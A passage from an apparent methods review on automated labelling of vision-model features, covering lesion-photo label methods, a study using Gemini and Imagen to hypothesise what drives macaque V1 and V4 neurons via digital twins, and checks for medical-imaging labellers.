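Labels written with negatives raised scores by an average of 35% over the diagnoses alone, and labels written from exemplars raised them by 13%. The benefit depended heavily on how the program chose among the candidates. Negatives made no difference to CLIP-Dissect, while the two subtraction methods had the largest percentage gains, partly because full subtraction started from a low score. The best combination scored 0.253 and CLIP-Dissect with diagnoses alone scored 0.215, a small gap given standard errors of about 0.02 on each.

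Full subtraction did worse on lesion photographs than on everyday ones because lesion photographs look so alike, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.96 between exemplars and negatives. Researchers working with uniform images such as X-rays should measure this similarity first and start with a smaller γ.

For one feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which names a technique for examining hair and scalp. The negative images were close-ups of the same kind, and the subtraction method returned "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. No dermatologist rated the labels, and Bouanani and colleagues say experts should assess whether the labels are useful.

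### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar pipeline to neurons recorded from macaques. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. For each neuron they used a digital twin, a network trained on the recorded responses to predict the neuron's response to any image.

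1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet images. The researchers keep the 15 images with the highest predictions and, if the neuron has enough baseline activity to suppress, the 15 with the lowest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro describes each image in a long paragraph, with enough detail for someone to redraw it.
3. Gemini reads the captions and writes a hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron. For one V4 neuron, this was an eye-like shape with high contrast.
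4. Gemini turns the hypothesis into 15 prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 draws them.
5. A program rotates, shifts and rescales each picture to find the version with the strongest predicted effect.

Lad and colleagues used captions because vision-language models have difficulty comparing many images at once. To check the captions, they used Imagen to generate new images from them. The new images resembled the originals much more than they resembled unrelated images.

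The next table gives the percentage of neurons whose responses to the pictures reached an extreme part of their range on ImageNet. The random images went through the same rotation, shifting and rescaling.

| Neurons reaching the threshold (%) | V1, from hypothesis | V1, random images | V4, from hypothesis | V4, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.1 | 96.1 | 8.8 |
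| Excited above the 99th percentile | 80.6 | 0.7 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| Suppressed below the 5th percentile | 56.6 | 23.5 | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| Suppressed below the 1st percentile | 47.8 | 4.0 | 78.9 | 0.0 |

The hypotheses clearly capture something about what excites these modelled neurons, but the random baseline may be too low. The paper describes the success rates as those of the best generated picture. One random ImageNet image in 20 exceeds the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 would exceed it for about 54% of neurons even without rotation. The published baseline of 8% to 9% therefore can't come from the best of 15 random images. Elsewhere the paper refers to median responses, and the comparison is fair if both columns use medians.

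Even against the best of 15, the excitation results would be well above chance, since only about 14% of neurons would pass the 99th percentile by chance. The V1 suppression result of 56.6% at the 5th percentile would be barely above chance.

#### What depends on the model of the neuron

Every success rate in the table is based on the twins' predictions, because no monkey saw the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose twin's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the recorded responses, averaged over repeated viewings. At 0.4, a twin explains 16% of the variation in those averages. This rule excluded 16% of the recorded V1 neurons and 48% of those in V4, so the 96.1% success rate in V4 applies to about half of the neurons recorded there.

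The V4 twins are also built from an artificial vision model. Each predicts its neuron's response as a weighted sum of outputs from a ResNet-50 with fixed weights. The hypothesis is therefore a label for a direction inside ResNet-50, and it describes the biological neuron only as well as the twin predicts that neuron's responses.

Lad and colleagues warn that the components may share biases. The ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, the exemplars came from it, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlaps heavily with it. A twin might respond well to a typical ImageNet texture that Gemini describes easily and Imagen draws easily, even if the living neuron responds to something else. Animal experiments have supported twins of a similar design, but Lad and colleagues consider a direct test of these hypotheses essential.

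#### V1 as a known-answer test

Neuroscientists already know that V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles and to fine or coarse patterns. Gemini's hypotheses for V1 mentioned these features, and Lad and colleagues treat the match as a check on the method. The check is weaker than it seems because the prompt asked Gemini to describe orientation, size and contrast. Gemini may also have learned about V1 in training, although it wrote the hypotheses from captions.

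The generated pictures don't test the orientation in a hypothesis either. The program tried rotations through a full circle and kept the best one, so a hypothesis that wrongly specifies "vertical edges" could still succeed after the program turned the edges sideways. A better check would compare the angle in each hypothesis with the angle that the same neuron responded to most strongly in recordings.

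### Checks for specialised material

Before labelling any features, a researcher can test the labeller on known cases from the field. For chest X-rays, she could collect groups of images that share a confirmed finding, such as an enlarged heart, and similar images without it. The labeller should name the finding from the images, without reports or metadata. She should test the judge separately, with yes-or-no questions about single images. If either model fails on enlarged hearts, she can't use a low score for an enlarged-heart feature to draw conclusions about the feature.

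Recorded findings can also replace the judge in part of the scoring. If a feature's label is "pneumothorax", meaning a collapsed lung, the researcher can compare the feature's activations with confirmed diagnoses. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a feature that responds to tubes could match the diagnosis quite well. To tell whether the feature responds to the condition or the tube, she should include X-rays of an untreated pneumothorax and of a tube still in place after the lung has re-expanded. As in the MAIRA-2 study, all images from one patient should be in either the labelling set or the test set.

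A report that doesn't mention a finding is weak evidence that the finding is absent. Experts should therefore review some of the apparent errors, as well as labels for which no records exist. A radiologist who spends ten seconds on each image could judge 40 images for each of 50 features in about five and a half hours. A second radiologist should judge some of the same images to show how much experts agree.

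For biological neurons, the equivalent records are the responses measured while the animals viewed natural images. A judge could apply each hypothesis to images that the twin didn't train on and compare its answers with the recorded activity. This would test the labels against the neurons themselves without a new experiment, and could include neurons that the twins predict badly.
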